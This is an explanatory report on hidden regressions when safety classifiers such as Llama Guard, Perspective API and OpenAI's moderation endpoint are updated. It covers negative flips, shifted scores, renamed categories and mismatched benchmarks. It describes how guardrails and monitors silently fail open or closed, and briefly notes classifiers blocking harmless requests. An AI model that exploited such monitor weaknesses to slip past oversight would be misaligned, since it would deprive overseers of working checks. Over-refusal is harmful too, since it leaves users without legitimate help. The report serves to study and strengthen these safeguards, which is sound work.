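# Hidden Regressions When Safety Classifiers Are Updated

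## Safety classifiers, their thresholds and the people who rely on them

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels or scores text, images or behaviour as safe or unsafe. Companies use these classifiers to catch chatbot requests for weapon-making instructions, for example, or abuse in online comments, and often let software act on the output without human review. A classifier is called a guardrail if it blocks what it flags and a monitor if it only reports it. The provider is the company that trains the classifier and releases new versions. The deployer builds a product that relies on the classifier's decisions, and may have no say in when the provider updates it.

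Providers retrain their classifiers often because attackers change their methods and every version makes mistakes. A new version can be better on average and still do damage, because the deployer has tuned a product to the old one. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a paper from the technology company Cisco, notes that retraining tends to change a detector's scores, which "breaks downstream users of the model".

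### What goes in and what comes out

A safety classifier checks a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, or the two together. Filtering prompts blocks harmful requests before the chatbot sees them, whereas if only responses are filtered, the chatbot can still answer them harmlessly. NVIDIA's page for Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier reports that in internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering responses did, but also caused more refusals.

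Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate language model used only to classify content. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, version 3 is a general-purpose Llama 3.1 model that Meta fine-tuned to write either "safe" or "unsafe", with codes after "unsafe" for the categories violated, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of a code interpreter). This output doesn't include a score, so Meta takes the probability that the model assigned to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer and uses it as the probability of "unsafe". Other guard models let the developer define harm. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), for example, classify content against a policy that the developer writes.

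A deployer can also use a hosted classifier. OpenAI's moderation service takes text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment or self-harm. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service in which the deployer chooses a confidence level ("High", "Medium and above" or "Low and above") instead of a number. The service can either only log violations or block them, so it can serve as a monitor or a guardrail. The provider of a hosted service can replace the model without any change to the deployer's code. OpenAI plans to do so continuously, and warns that policies built on its category scores "may need recalibration over time".

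The third common form is the probe, a small classifier that works inside the chatbot. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Engineers train the probe, which is sometimes just a weighted sum, to read these activations. The larger model is called the probe's backbone. Because the backbone computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

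### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a decision at the threshold: the classifier flags every input that scores at or above it. Wikipedia's ORES, a service that scores edits for vandalism and other damage, is older and simpler than a guard model, but the arithmetic is the same and its makers published their counts. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, give these test results for the English-language damage model:

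| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 412 | 331 | 743 |
| Harmless edits | 713 | 17,989 | 18,702 |
| Total | 1,125 | 18,320 | 19,445 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 412 of 743, or 55%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 713 of 18,702, or 3.8%. Together these two rates are the classifier's operating point. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Of the 1,125 flagged edits, 412 were damaging, or 37%. (ORES lists 34%, slightly less than the counts give.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and comes to 0.44. Accuracy, the share of all edits that the model classifies correctly, is 94.6%, but a model that flagged nothing would reach 96.2%. Google's machine-learning course advises against using accuracy on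 data this imbalanced.

Precision and F1 have a less obvious weakness, which is that they change with the proportion of harmful inputs. The false-positive rate, as Berlin points out, depends only on benign ones. If half the edits ORES scored were damaging, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would rise from 37% to 94% and its F1 from 0.44 to 0.70. Benchmarks often have such a mix. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guard models on a purpose-built benchmark that is 54.7% unsafe. A deployer whose traffic is nearly all harmless should expect much lower precision than the paper reports.

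Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Wikipedia's patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits, can query ORES for the threshold that leaves them the fewest edits to review while still catching at least 75% of damaging edits. One query returned a threshold of 0.32, with a false-positive rate of 8.7% and precision of 23%. At that threshold, 89% of edits needed no review.

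AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. Google's course stresses that this holds wherever the threshold is set. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking; the ORES damage model scored 0.923. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) makes this point about probes. If every score rises by 0.05 and the threshold stays at 0.80, AUROC is unchanged, but every benign input that used to score between 0.75 and 0.80 becomes a false positive. AUROC, F1 and accuracy are the usual candidates for the headline metric, the single overall figure by which a provider judges a release.

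A false-positive rate reported for a specific threshold can still mislead if it was estimated rather than counted at that threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines a public implementation that estimated false-positive rates by drawing straight lines between known points on the curve. For one classifier, it reported a rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but direct counting found 23 false positives among 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%.

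Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons in writing before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When its false-positive rate was held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that output only the label gave scores that tracked its accuracy well, which left room to adjust its threshold.

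A deployer can also set a threshold by choosing how to treat a borderline label instead of choosing a number. Qwen Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for borderline content. When Harsh and colleagues counted this label as unsafe, they measured recall of 84% and precision of 69%. When they counted it as safe, recall was 47% and precision was 89%, and the model fell from first to tenth in their recall ranking.

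### What deployers build on the output

The simplest thing for customers to build is a private cut-off. *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications*, from the moderation company Hive, shows customers how to set one for each category and send uncertain cases to human moderators. Moderation API, another vendor, suggests comparing the scores of items that reviewers have already allowed with those of items they have rejected, and putting the review zone where the two groups' scores overlap. It says this becomes useful after a few hundred decisions. Setting a cut-off this way takes a good deal of human work, all of it based on the scores of one classifier version.

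Operators often set several thresholds on the same score. Berlin gives the example of a security product that blocks inputs above a score that only 0.1% of benign inputs reach, raises an alert at the 1% level and escalates at the 10% level. On Wikipedia, a bot that reverts edits automatically might require precision of at least 90%, while patrollers using the same model set the much lower threshold described above. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to save money. Their system allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest, less than a tenth of the total, to a full language model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar design, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In a month of use, that system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. In any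 two-stage system like these, if the first stage's scores drift, the number of inputs sent to the second stage changes, and so does the cost of running it.

When people review a classifier's flags, their alert budget is the number of false alarms they can handle. *Gate AI* (2026) holds its detector to a false-positive rate of 1% in its evaluation because users report alert fatigue at around that rate and begin to ignore or bypass the detector. On a million benign prompts a day, a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms. If an update raises the rate to 2%, the same team has to review 20,000.

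Deployers patch individual mistakes too. Microsoft recommends blocklists, which catch listed terms that its classifier misses, and custom categories for policies that the standard ones do not fit. Allowlists exempt phrases or users that the classifier keeps flagging wrongly. Blocklists and allowlists are in effect records of one version's errors, and the next version will make different ones. Deployers also write rules that refer to a category by name or code, such as Moderation API's "Toxicity is Flagged". These rules depend on the name keeping the same meaning.

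### Kinds of update, and what counts as a regression

The most familiar update is a new set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The change can be as small as compressing the model. Meta offers a version of Llama Guard 3 that is about 40% smaller and says the impact on performance is very small. The figures for English support that, but recall on responses in other languages fell from 80.5% to 78.5%. New training data usually comes with new weights, and sometimes with a new base model too. For Llama Guard 4, Meta cut down a different, larger model and trained it on the earlier versions' data plus more.

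A provider may also revise the list of harms. In Llama Guard 2, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, S9 meant hate and S11 sexual content. In versions 3 and 4, S9 means indiscriminate weapons and S11 suicide and self-harm. If a dating site had a rule that silently deleted messages labeled S11, the rule would still run without an error message after the upgrade, but it would let sexual content through and delete messages about suicide and self-harm.

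The provider can change a classifier's decisions without changing the model, by moving the threshold behind the overall flag or changing what "High" covers. The ranking of inputs stays the same. Decisions can also change when a probe's weights and threshold stay fixed but someone replaces the backbone underneath, because the probe then reads activations it wasn't fitted to. Shire and Kim say that such a guardrail fails closed when the share of benign prompts it flags at least doubles, and fails open when that share falls to half or less. In either case, the deployer still believes the old rate holds.

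A regression, in the software engineering sense used here, is something that worked before an update and fails after it. A classifier update can cause a regression without any misclassification, because the test is whether the deployer's product still works. For example, the dating site's rule would break even if Llama Guard 3 labelled every message correctly.

More often, though, an updated classifier gets an input wrong that the old version got right, which is called a negative flip. Meta's own comparison of Llama Guard 2 with Llama Guard 3 gives an example. On English responses, F1 rose from 0.877 to 0.939 and the false-positive rate fell from 8.1% to 4.0%. In Spanish, F1 barely changed, from 0.876 to 0.875, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 2.3%. A deployer with Spanish-speaking users who looked only at F1 would have missed that rise. It implies at least 22 negative flips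 per 1,000 benign inputs. There may have been more, because the rates don't show flips that were offset by corrections on other inputs.

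## How decisions change while the headline score stays the same

A headline metric can stay level after an update for at least five reasons. Corrections can offset new mistakes. All the scores can move together, which leaves AUROC unchanged. An average can combine groups that moved in opposite directions. The provider can rename or rearrange the outputs without changing the judgements behind them. The provider's test prompts can also differ from the deployer's traffic. Several of these can apply to one update, but finding them takes different measurements.

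### Corrections that offset new mistakes

Suppose a provider tests two versions on the same 10,000 prompts. The old version gets 9,200 right and the new one 9,250, so accuracy rises from 92.0% to 92.5%. Sorting the prompts by both results gives this table:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,800 | 400 | 9,200 |
| Old version wrong | 450 | 350 | 800 |
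| Total | 9,250 | 750 | 10,000 |

The 400 prompts that only the old version got right are called negative flips, and the 450 that only the new version got right are positive flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all test inputs, which is 4.0% here. The positive flip rate, calculated the same way, is 4.5%.

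The old version's errors are the prompts that the new version fixed plus those that both get wrong. The new version's errors are the prompts that it broke plus those that both get wrong. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared errors:

new error rate − old error rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

In the example, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 7.5% because the new version fixed 4.5% of prompts and broke 4.0%. Accuracy measures only the net change of half a point, which would be the same if the new version had fixed 50 prompts and broken none, or fixed 800 and broken 750.

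Those 750 negative flips are the most that the two accuracies allow. In a negative flip, the old version classified an input correctly and the new version gets it wrong, so the negative flip rate can't exceed the old version's accuracy or the new version's error rate, whichever is smaller. This limit is lower for more accurate classifiers, and is 1% when both versions are 99% accurate.

If the two versions made their errors independently, the negative flip rate would be the old accuracy times the new error rate, or 6.9% in the example. The actual rate is usually lower because both versions tend to get the same inputs wrong. When Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, its error rate was 30.2% the first time and 30.3% the second. The negative flip rate was 6.4%, about a third of the rate expected if the errors were independent, but far more than the 0.1-point difference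 in error rate.

Safety classifiers behave similarly. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a toxicity classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. They kept the 35 copies whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. On average, two of these disagreed on 8.3% of texts, and on 34.2% of texts at least two of the 35 gave different verdicts. If two copies are equally accurate, half of their disagreements are negative flips, so replacing one with the other would turn about 4% of decisions from right to wrong with no new data and no change of policy. The test sets were deliberately difficult (the published model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 83%), so the copies would probably disagree less on ordinary traffic. But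 they also disagreed about texts on which the human annotators had been unanimous.

A large gain in accuracy doesn't prevent flips either. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied general language models, including five updates within a model family that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one programming test, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. (Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the number of inputs the old version got right, which would turn the 4.0% in the example into 4.3%.) The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but little better than chance on that programming test, so the flips weren't simply borderline cases.

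Flips can also affect some deployers more than others. Suppose a health-information service sends 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, all benign medical questions. The old version wrongly flagged 40 of them. The new version corrects 10 of those errors but adds 240 new ones, so it wrongly flags 270, and the service's false-positive rate rises from 4% to 27%. On the other 9,000 prompts, errors fall from 760 to 480. The provider's overall error rate therefore improves by half a point, and most of its customers would also see an improvement.

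The negative flip rate reveals regressions that the headline score can hide. Computing it requires both versions' decisions on each prompt, not just their totals. If equal numbers of decisions flip in each direction among the harmful prompts, and the same is true among the benign ones, the totals don't change, so recall, false-positive rate, precision and F1 all stay the same.

For a classifier that only flags or passes, part of the job needs no labels. Every changed decision is then a flip of one kind or the other, so the share of changed decisions equals the negative flip rate plus the positive flip rate. Combining this with the identity above gives:

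negative flip rate = (share of decisions changed + change in error rate) / 2

In the example, 8.5% of decisions changed and the error rate fell by 0.5 points, so the negative flip rate is 4.0%. If a provider publishes the accuracy of both versions and the share of changed decisions on the same test set, readers can calculate the negative flip rate themselves.

### Scores that shift together

Raising every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, but if the threshold stays fixed, benign inputs that were just below it are now flagged. Assuming benign scores are normally distributed gives a rough estimate of how many.

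Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs and 75% of harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, the classifier now flags every benign input that used to score at least 1.83. This raises the share of benign inputs flagged to 3.4% and recall to 88%.

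AUROC is 0.983 before and after. *When Less is More* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives the formula for normally distributed scores. In terms of harmful and benign inputs it is:

AUROC = Φ((harmful mean − benign mean) / √(harmful variance + benign variance))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A common shift adds the same amount to both means, so it cancels out.

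The same shift does proportionally more harm at stricter thresholds:

| Benign inputs flagged before | After a shift of half a standard deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |

When a product sets several thresholds on one score, the strictest often triggers automatic blocking. It is also the hardest to check, because a test set of 1,000 benign prompts would produce about one false positive before the shift and five after it.

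A downward shift in scores is easier to miss. If every score falls by 0.5, the threshold that flagged 1% of benign inputs now flags only 0.24%, which users will welcome, but recall drops from 75% to 57%.

Real updates can move the operating point much further than this. Shire and Kim measured one that raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15% while its AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

Scores can also spread out or bunch together without changing order. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed three sets of predicted probabilities with the same AUROC, 0.825, but calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. A slope near 1 means the probabilities are about as spread out as they should be; a higher slope means they are too cautious, and a lower one means they are too extreme. A deployer using a cut-off of 0.8 would get different decisions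 from each set. In the normal example, multiplying every score by 1.25 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.1% without changing the average benign score.

If an update only shifts or stretches the scores, the ranking is intact and a new threshold would undo the change. But equal AUROC doesn't guarantee an intact ranking. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) points out that curves of different shapes can enclose the same area if they cross. Suppose the new version gives harmful inputs a mean score of 2.37 and half the old standard deviation, and leaves benign scores unchanged. AUROC is still 0.983. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the new version is slightly better, with recall of 93% against 91%. At 1%, its recall is 54%, against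 75% for the old version, and no threshold can raise its recall without also raising the false-positive rate.

To find a shift or a stretch, the deployer has to measure the false-positive rate and recall at the threshold in use. The deployer can't detect either change from a release note that gives "recall at a 1% false-positive rate" for both versions, because that figure uses a threshold chosen separately for each version. It would reveal crossed curves, though, so both measurements are worth having. Most deployers have plenty of the benign prompts needed to measure the false-positive rate, but the labelled harmful prompts needed to measure recall are scarcer.

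### Averages that hide opposite movements

The change in the overall error rate is the sum of the changes in each group's error rate, weighted by the group's share of the test set. In the first example, medical questions are 10% of the prompts and their error rate rises by 23 points, which adds 2.3 points to the overall rate. The error rate on the other 90% falls by 3.1 points, which subtracts 2.8 points. The overall rate therefore falls by half a point, which is the improvement the provider reports.

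The smaller a group is, the more its error rate can rise without much change in the headline score. If a language makes up 1% of the test prompts, a classifier could go from no errors in that language to errors on half its prompts, and the headline score would fall by only half a point.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes results that show this in a guardrail used by customers. The Chinese security company Sangfor updated the guardrail six times between April and June 2026, each time to cover a new threat. The fourth update added requests that facilitate gambling, and F1 on those rose from 60 to 99 out of 100. Average F1 over six public safety benchmarks barely moved, from 86.2 to 86.4, but F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 on one of them, OpenAIM, and rose from 89.2 to 92.4 on another, CHi-S. The paper describes general competence as intact across the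 versions, which is fair for the average, but a deployer whose traffic resembled OpenAIM would have reason to disagree.

Sangfor's release rule is stricter than one based on an average because it checks each threat covered by earlier updates separately. But a version still passes if F1 on each of those threats falls by no more than five points, so a loss the size of the one on OpenAIM would be allowed.

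Retraining alone can affect groups unequally. In one set of models that differed only in their random seeds, Gomez and colleagues found that conflicting decisions were about twice as common for racist texts as for misogynist or misandrist ones. Decisions on racist texts would therefore be less stable from one version to the next, even if nobody had tried to change them.

The remedy is to report recall and the false-positive rate for each group. Switching to a macro average, which counts every group equally, helps less. It would give a small language more influence, but gains in one language could still cancel losses in another. Providers also tend to break results down by category of harm, and benign medical questions don't belong to any such category, so all 240 of the medical deployer's new false positives could be missing from the breakdown. To find them, providers would need to split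 the benign prompts by topic, language or customer.

### New labels for the same judgement

Renumbered category codes, like those in Llama Guard, can break a deployer's rules even if every judgement stays the same. Splitting a category does subtler damage. Suppose a deployer removes everything labelled "violence", 1,000 items a day, and the new version labels 300 of them "graphic violence" instead. The classifier still correctly flags all 1,000, but the deployer's rule now removes only 700.

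If the provider relabels its test set to match the new category list, its accuracy on categories stays the same. Its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe stays the same whether or not it relabels. Safe/unsafe accuracy also doesn't show when items move between existing categories. A message that moves from "self-harm" to "violence" is still correctly labeled unsafe, so it doesn't count as a flip, but an app that answers self-harm messages with a helpline number will no longer give that user the number.

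A change in output format can have the same effect. If a new version adds a third label for borderline content, a rule that blocks only "unsafe" will let that content through. If a guard model starts giving its reasoning first, software that reads only the first word will miss the verdict. These failures are more dangerous when the rule keeps running than when they produce an error message.

A changed category list also makes it hard to tell how an update changed the model itself. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparison because the list of hazards had changed along with the model.

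No accuracy metric is designed to catch these failures. A deployer can catch them by running saved inputs through both versions of the classifier and the product's own rules, then counting the inputs that the product now blocks, deletes or escalates differently. A cruder check is to count how often each label appears before and after the update. In the example, the total number of flags is steady but "violence" drops by 30%, which is reason enough to check the release notes.

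### Test prompts unlike the deployer's traffic

Every metric so far describes only the prompts it was computed on. A test set can give misleading results most simply by containing too many harmful prompts. As Baygin and colleagues show, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs passed, weighted by the proportions of harmful and benign inputs. An update that raises both recall and the false-positive rate by four points therefore leaves accuracy unchanged on a test set that is half harmful, but lowers it by 3.9 points on traffic that is 1% harmful.

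The same update can even raise F1 on one dataset and lower it on another, depending on the share of inputs that are harmful. In the earlier example of a shift, recall rose from 75% to 88% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. On a benchmark where half the inputs are harmful, F1 rises from 0.85 to 0.92. If one input in a thousand is harmful, F1 falls from 0.13 to 0.05. Precision falls from 7% to 2.5%, so reviewers go from finding one harmful item in every 14 flags to one in every 40.

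Correcting for the proportion of harmful inputs doesn't help if the benign inputs in the benchmark differ in kind from those the classifier sees in use. Before its first update, the Sangfor guardrail had F1 scores between 77 and 94 on the six public benchmarks. When Ming and colleagues tested that version on role-play prompts drawn mostly from real traffic, it flagged 67% of the benign ones, which would have made it unusable for a storytelling app. F1 on the role-play set was still 84, partly because about two-thirds of the prompts were harmful and partly because F1 doesn't count benign inputs that the classifier correctly passes. This fault was in a single version, but an update could introduce a similar one unnoticed if the public benchmarks contain little role-play.

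The same query can also reach the classifier with documents added, because many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document collection and pastes what it finds into the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measures how often a guardrail's verdict on a query changes once documents are added. A benchmark of queries without documents can't show whether an update has made such changes more common.

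Writing style can also affect how well a fixed threshold works. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate correct from incorrect medical answers, a different task from safety classification but one that uses the same kind of classifier. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 64% to 74% on textbook wording and 54% to 68% on other styles, such as patients' own words. The paper concludes that a threshold tuned on one style doesn't carry over to another, even where AUROC does.

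A deployer can detect a mismatch of this kind by measuring the operating point on its own traffic, in the form in which it reaches the classifier. A full measurement needs labels, but a deployer whose traffic is nearly all benign can estimate most of this without them, because nearly every input that only the new version flags will be a false positive. The medical deployer would only need to run its 1,000 questions through both versions, which would show 240 new flags and 10 that had gone away.

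## What past updates to moderation services changed

Four services have enough of a public record to show what their updates did: Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard, and the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Researchers have measured large changes in what these classifiers flag, but hardly any deployer has published how such a change affected a product. The best-documented harm is to researchers who used Perspective as a measuring instrument and to Fable 5 users whose harmless requests Anthropic acknowledges blocking. Most other claims of harm are inferred from test results. For example, if recall falls in one language, products in that language will presumably miss more harmful content, but nobody has counted the additional misses.

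### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threats and profanity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment sections of large publishers.

The main evidence on its updates comes from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts. The dataset's makers used Perspective to pick about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and cut each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to language models to see whether the models continue with abuse. The published scores date from before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*,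 sent the same text to the service again in February 2023:

| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 ("toxic") | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Other prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Whole sentences from 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 46%. (Pozzobon and colleagues write 49%, which doesn't match their counts.) They also found that 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, so about 10,300 must have changed from toxic to non-toxic. In total, roughly one decision in ten changed.

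The loss was greater at higher thresholds. A deployer who flagged whole sentences at a threshold of 0.5 would have had half as many flags, while one who automatically removed them at 0.75 would have had 79% fewer removals.

On ordinary traffic the drop in flags would probably be smaller, because the dataset contains far more high-scoring text than the web does. In the dataset, 47% of toxic prompts lost the label and 0.3% of the others gained it. Suppose the same rates applied to 100,000 comments of which the old version flagged 1,000. About 470 flags would disappear and 300 new ones would appear, so the total would fall by less than a fifth, to about 820. A deployer watching only the total might not investigate, although more than a third of the remaining flags would be on comments that the old version had passed. (Ordinary comments mostly score very low, so the real number of new flags would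 probably be smaller and the drop larger.)

Many of the changes look like corrections. The old version gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to a sentence opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the new one gave it 0.01. A phrase about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new version also caught profanities that the old one had missed, some of them unusual compounds. But these examples come from a list of the largest changes, and nobody has labelled the other 10,000 or so prompts, so the negative flip rate can't be calculated. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common among the prompts that lost the toxic label. Jigsaw may have reduced a known fault, scoring texts as toxic merely for mentioning an identity, or the new version may have missed more abuse aimed at those groups.

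The harm to researchers is easier to establish. Stanford's HELM benchmark gave 37 language models the same 1,000 prompts and used Perspective to score the toxicity of their output. It scored each model when the model joined the benchmark and kept that score. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same saved output. The toxic share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th place to 23rd in the ranking from least to most toxic. Only 13 models' scores changed, but there were 24 changes in rank. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its score stayed at 10.1%.

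UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a similar problem. Its developers compared it with older methods using scores from an earlier paper. On the newer version of Perspective, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the older methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had originally.

Any deployer who stores scores and compares them later could make the same mistake. For example, a forum that suspends members when their average toxicity over a year passes a limit would be averaging scores from several versions of the classifier. No forum has reported this, so the harm is inferred. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A deployer could rescore such a set every week. This requires no labels and no cooperation from the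 provider, and it would have revealed Perspective's updates even when Jigsaw hadn't announced them.

Jigsaw had an announcement group for Perspective but said it couldn't notify users of every update. It also offered no way to call an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had to retrain the model because slurs and coded language change, but they object that it did so without version pins or a changelog. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They rely on Pozzobon and colleagues for evidence that the scores drifted, so their count shows how widely researchers used Perspective but not how many results are wrong.

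Perspective's last change will be its closure. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct migration support. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which will help researchers compare a replacement with the original. A deployer also needs to compare the two on its own traffic, which requires scoring a sample with Perspective before it closes.

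### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

In August 2023 a developer posted a notice from OpenAI on the company's forum, under the title *Moderation Model Changed*. OpenAI announced that text-moderation-latest would change the next day, with "improved performance across all categories", and that no action was required. A second model, text-moderation-stable, would stay the same for the time being. The developer had never specified a model in requests and asked which one applied. The only reply was not to worry, but also to check for false positives because the requests would be going to a new model.

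The thread documents confusion but no harm, and it shows that a version pin protects only deployers who know to set it. The first thing to check is therefore which model handles requests that don't name one. A day's notice is too short for a labelled comparison, but long enough to run a few thousand saved inputs through both models and count the changed decisions. This check is still needed when a provider promises better performance in every category, because the new model can still get wrong some inputs that the old one got right (negative flips). Such promises remain common. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* describes a release of November 2026 as having "higher recall for jailbreak attacks".

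A larger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced omni-moderation-latest, built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them, or 39 of the 40. OpenAI doesn't name the language that didn't improve. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure performance at an existing cut-off.

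*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) independently tested 19 guardrails, including OpenAI's older text model and its replacement. Its safety rules are based on more than 150 published policies, from companies' codes of conduct to European law. Its more than 100,000 test items were generated by language models and pair unsafe examples with safe ones on the same topic. On the items based on Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.088 with the older model to 0.198 with the replacement. It rose in 18 of the 23 categories and fell in two, where the older model already scored near zero. The scores are low partly because Instagram forbids many things that OpenAI's categories don't cover.

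This supports OpenAI's claim of a broad improvement, but such an improvement can still disrupt a product. Average recall on the Instagram items rose from 5% to 13%. A team that had sized its review queue for the old model would have received more than twice as many correct flags, plus any additional false positives.

The new model also added two categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", for advice on committing crimes. OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example. A product that blocks everything with the overall flag would start blocking such requests after switching models, even if its operator never decided to, and a crime-fiction site might not want that. Both effects are inferences from OpenAI's documentation and from tests, since no deployer has described them. To check for the second, a deployer can list the categories that triggered each flag in a sample and look for any that its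 own rules don't mention.

OpenAI also recalibrated the scores to better match the probability of a violation, so cut-offs tuned on the old model needed checking. It promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", but gave no figure. OpenAI's current guide warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration, which means the scores can still change. The guide's examples for general moderation all use the name omni-moderation-latest. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering, as Jigsaw did, a single name behind which the model may change. A deployer can test OpenAI's promise by sending the same saved inputs every month and recording how much the scores change.

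### Llama Guard

Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, so deployers decide when to upgrade and can run two versions side by side. They need to compare versions themselves because Meta's own comparisons have been hard to use.

Llama Guard 3 renumbered its categories, which was the most obvious hazard. Meta calls Llama Guard 4 a "drop-in replacement" for the larger Llama Guard 3 models. It kept the new category codes, but it classifies some content differently.

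The previous update also changed false-positive rates. Meta wrote that version 3 performed better than version 2 "with much lower false positive rates". That was correct in English, but the false-positive rate rose in three of the seven other languages. It tripled in French, from 1.2% to 3.6%, nearly doubled in Portuguese, from 3.2% to 6.0%, and also rose in Spanish. F1 still rose in six of the seven languages, including French, where it went from 0.911 to 0.943 because better recall outweighed the extra false positives.

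For version 4, Meta's model card, which Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces, gives these results for filtering responses. The version 3 figures follow from the changes that Meta lists:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, version 3 | 65% | 14% | 53% |
| English, version 4 | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Seven other languages, version 3 | 45% | 4% | 51% |
| Seven other languages, version 4 | 43% | 3% | 51% |

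Outside English, F1 stayed the same while recall fell by two points and the false-positive rate by one. Of every 1,000 harmful responses in those languages, version 4 misses about 20 more than version 3 did. A company with few harmful responses and many harmless ones might welcome this trade, while one that filters responses for children might not. Meta describes the results as matching or exceeding version 3's "overall performance", which is true of F1. The figures are averages over seven languages, so recall may have fallen much further in one of them.

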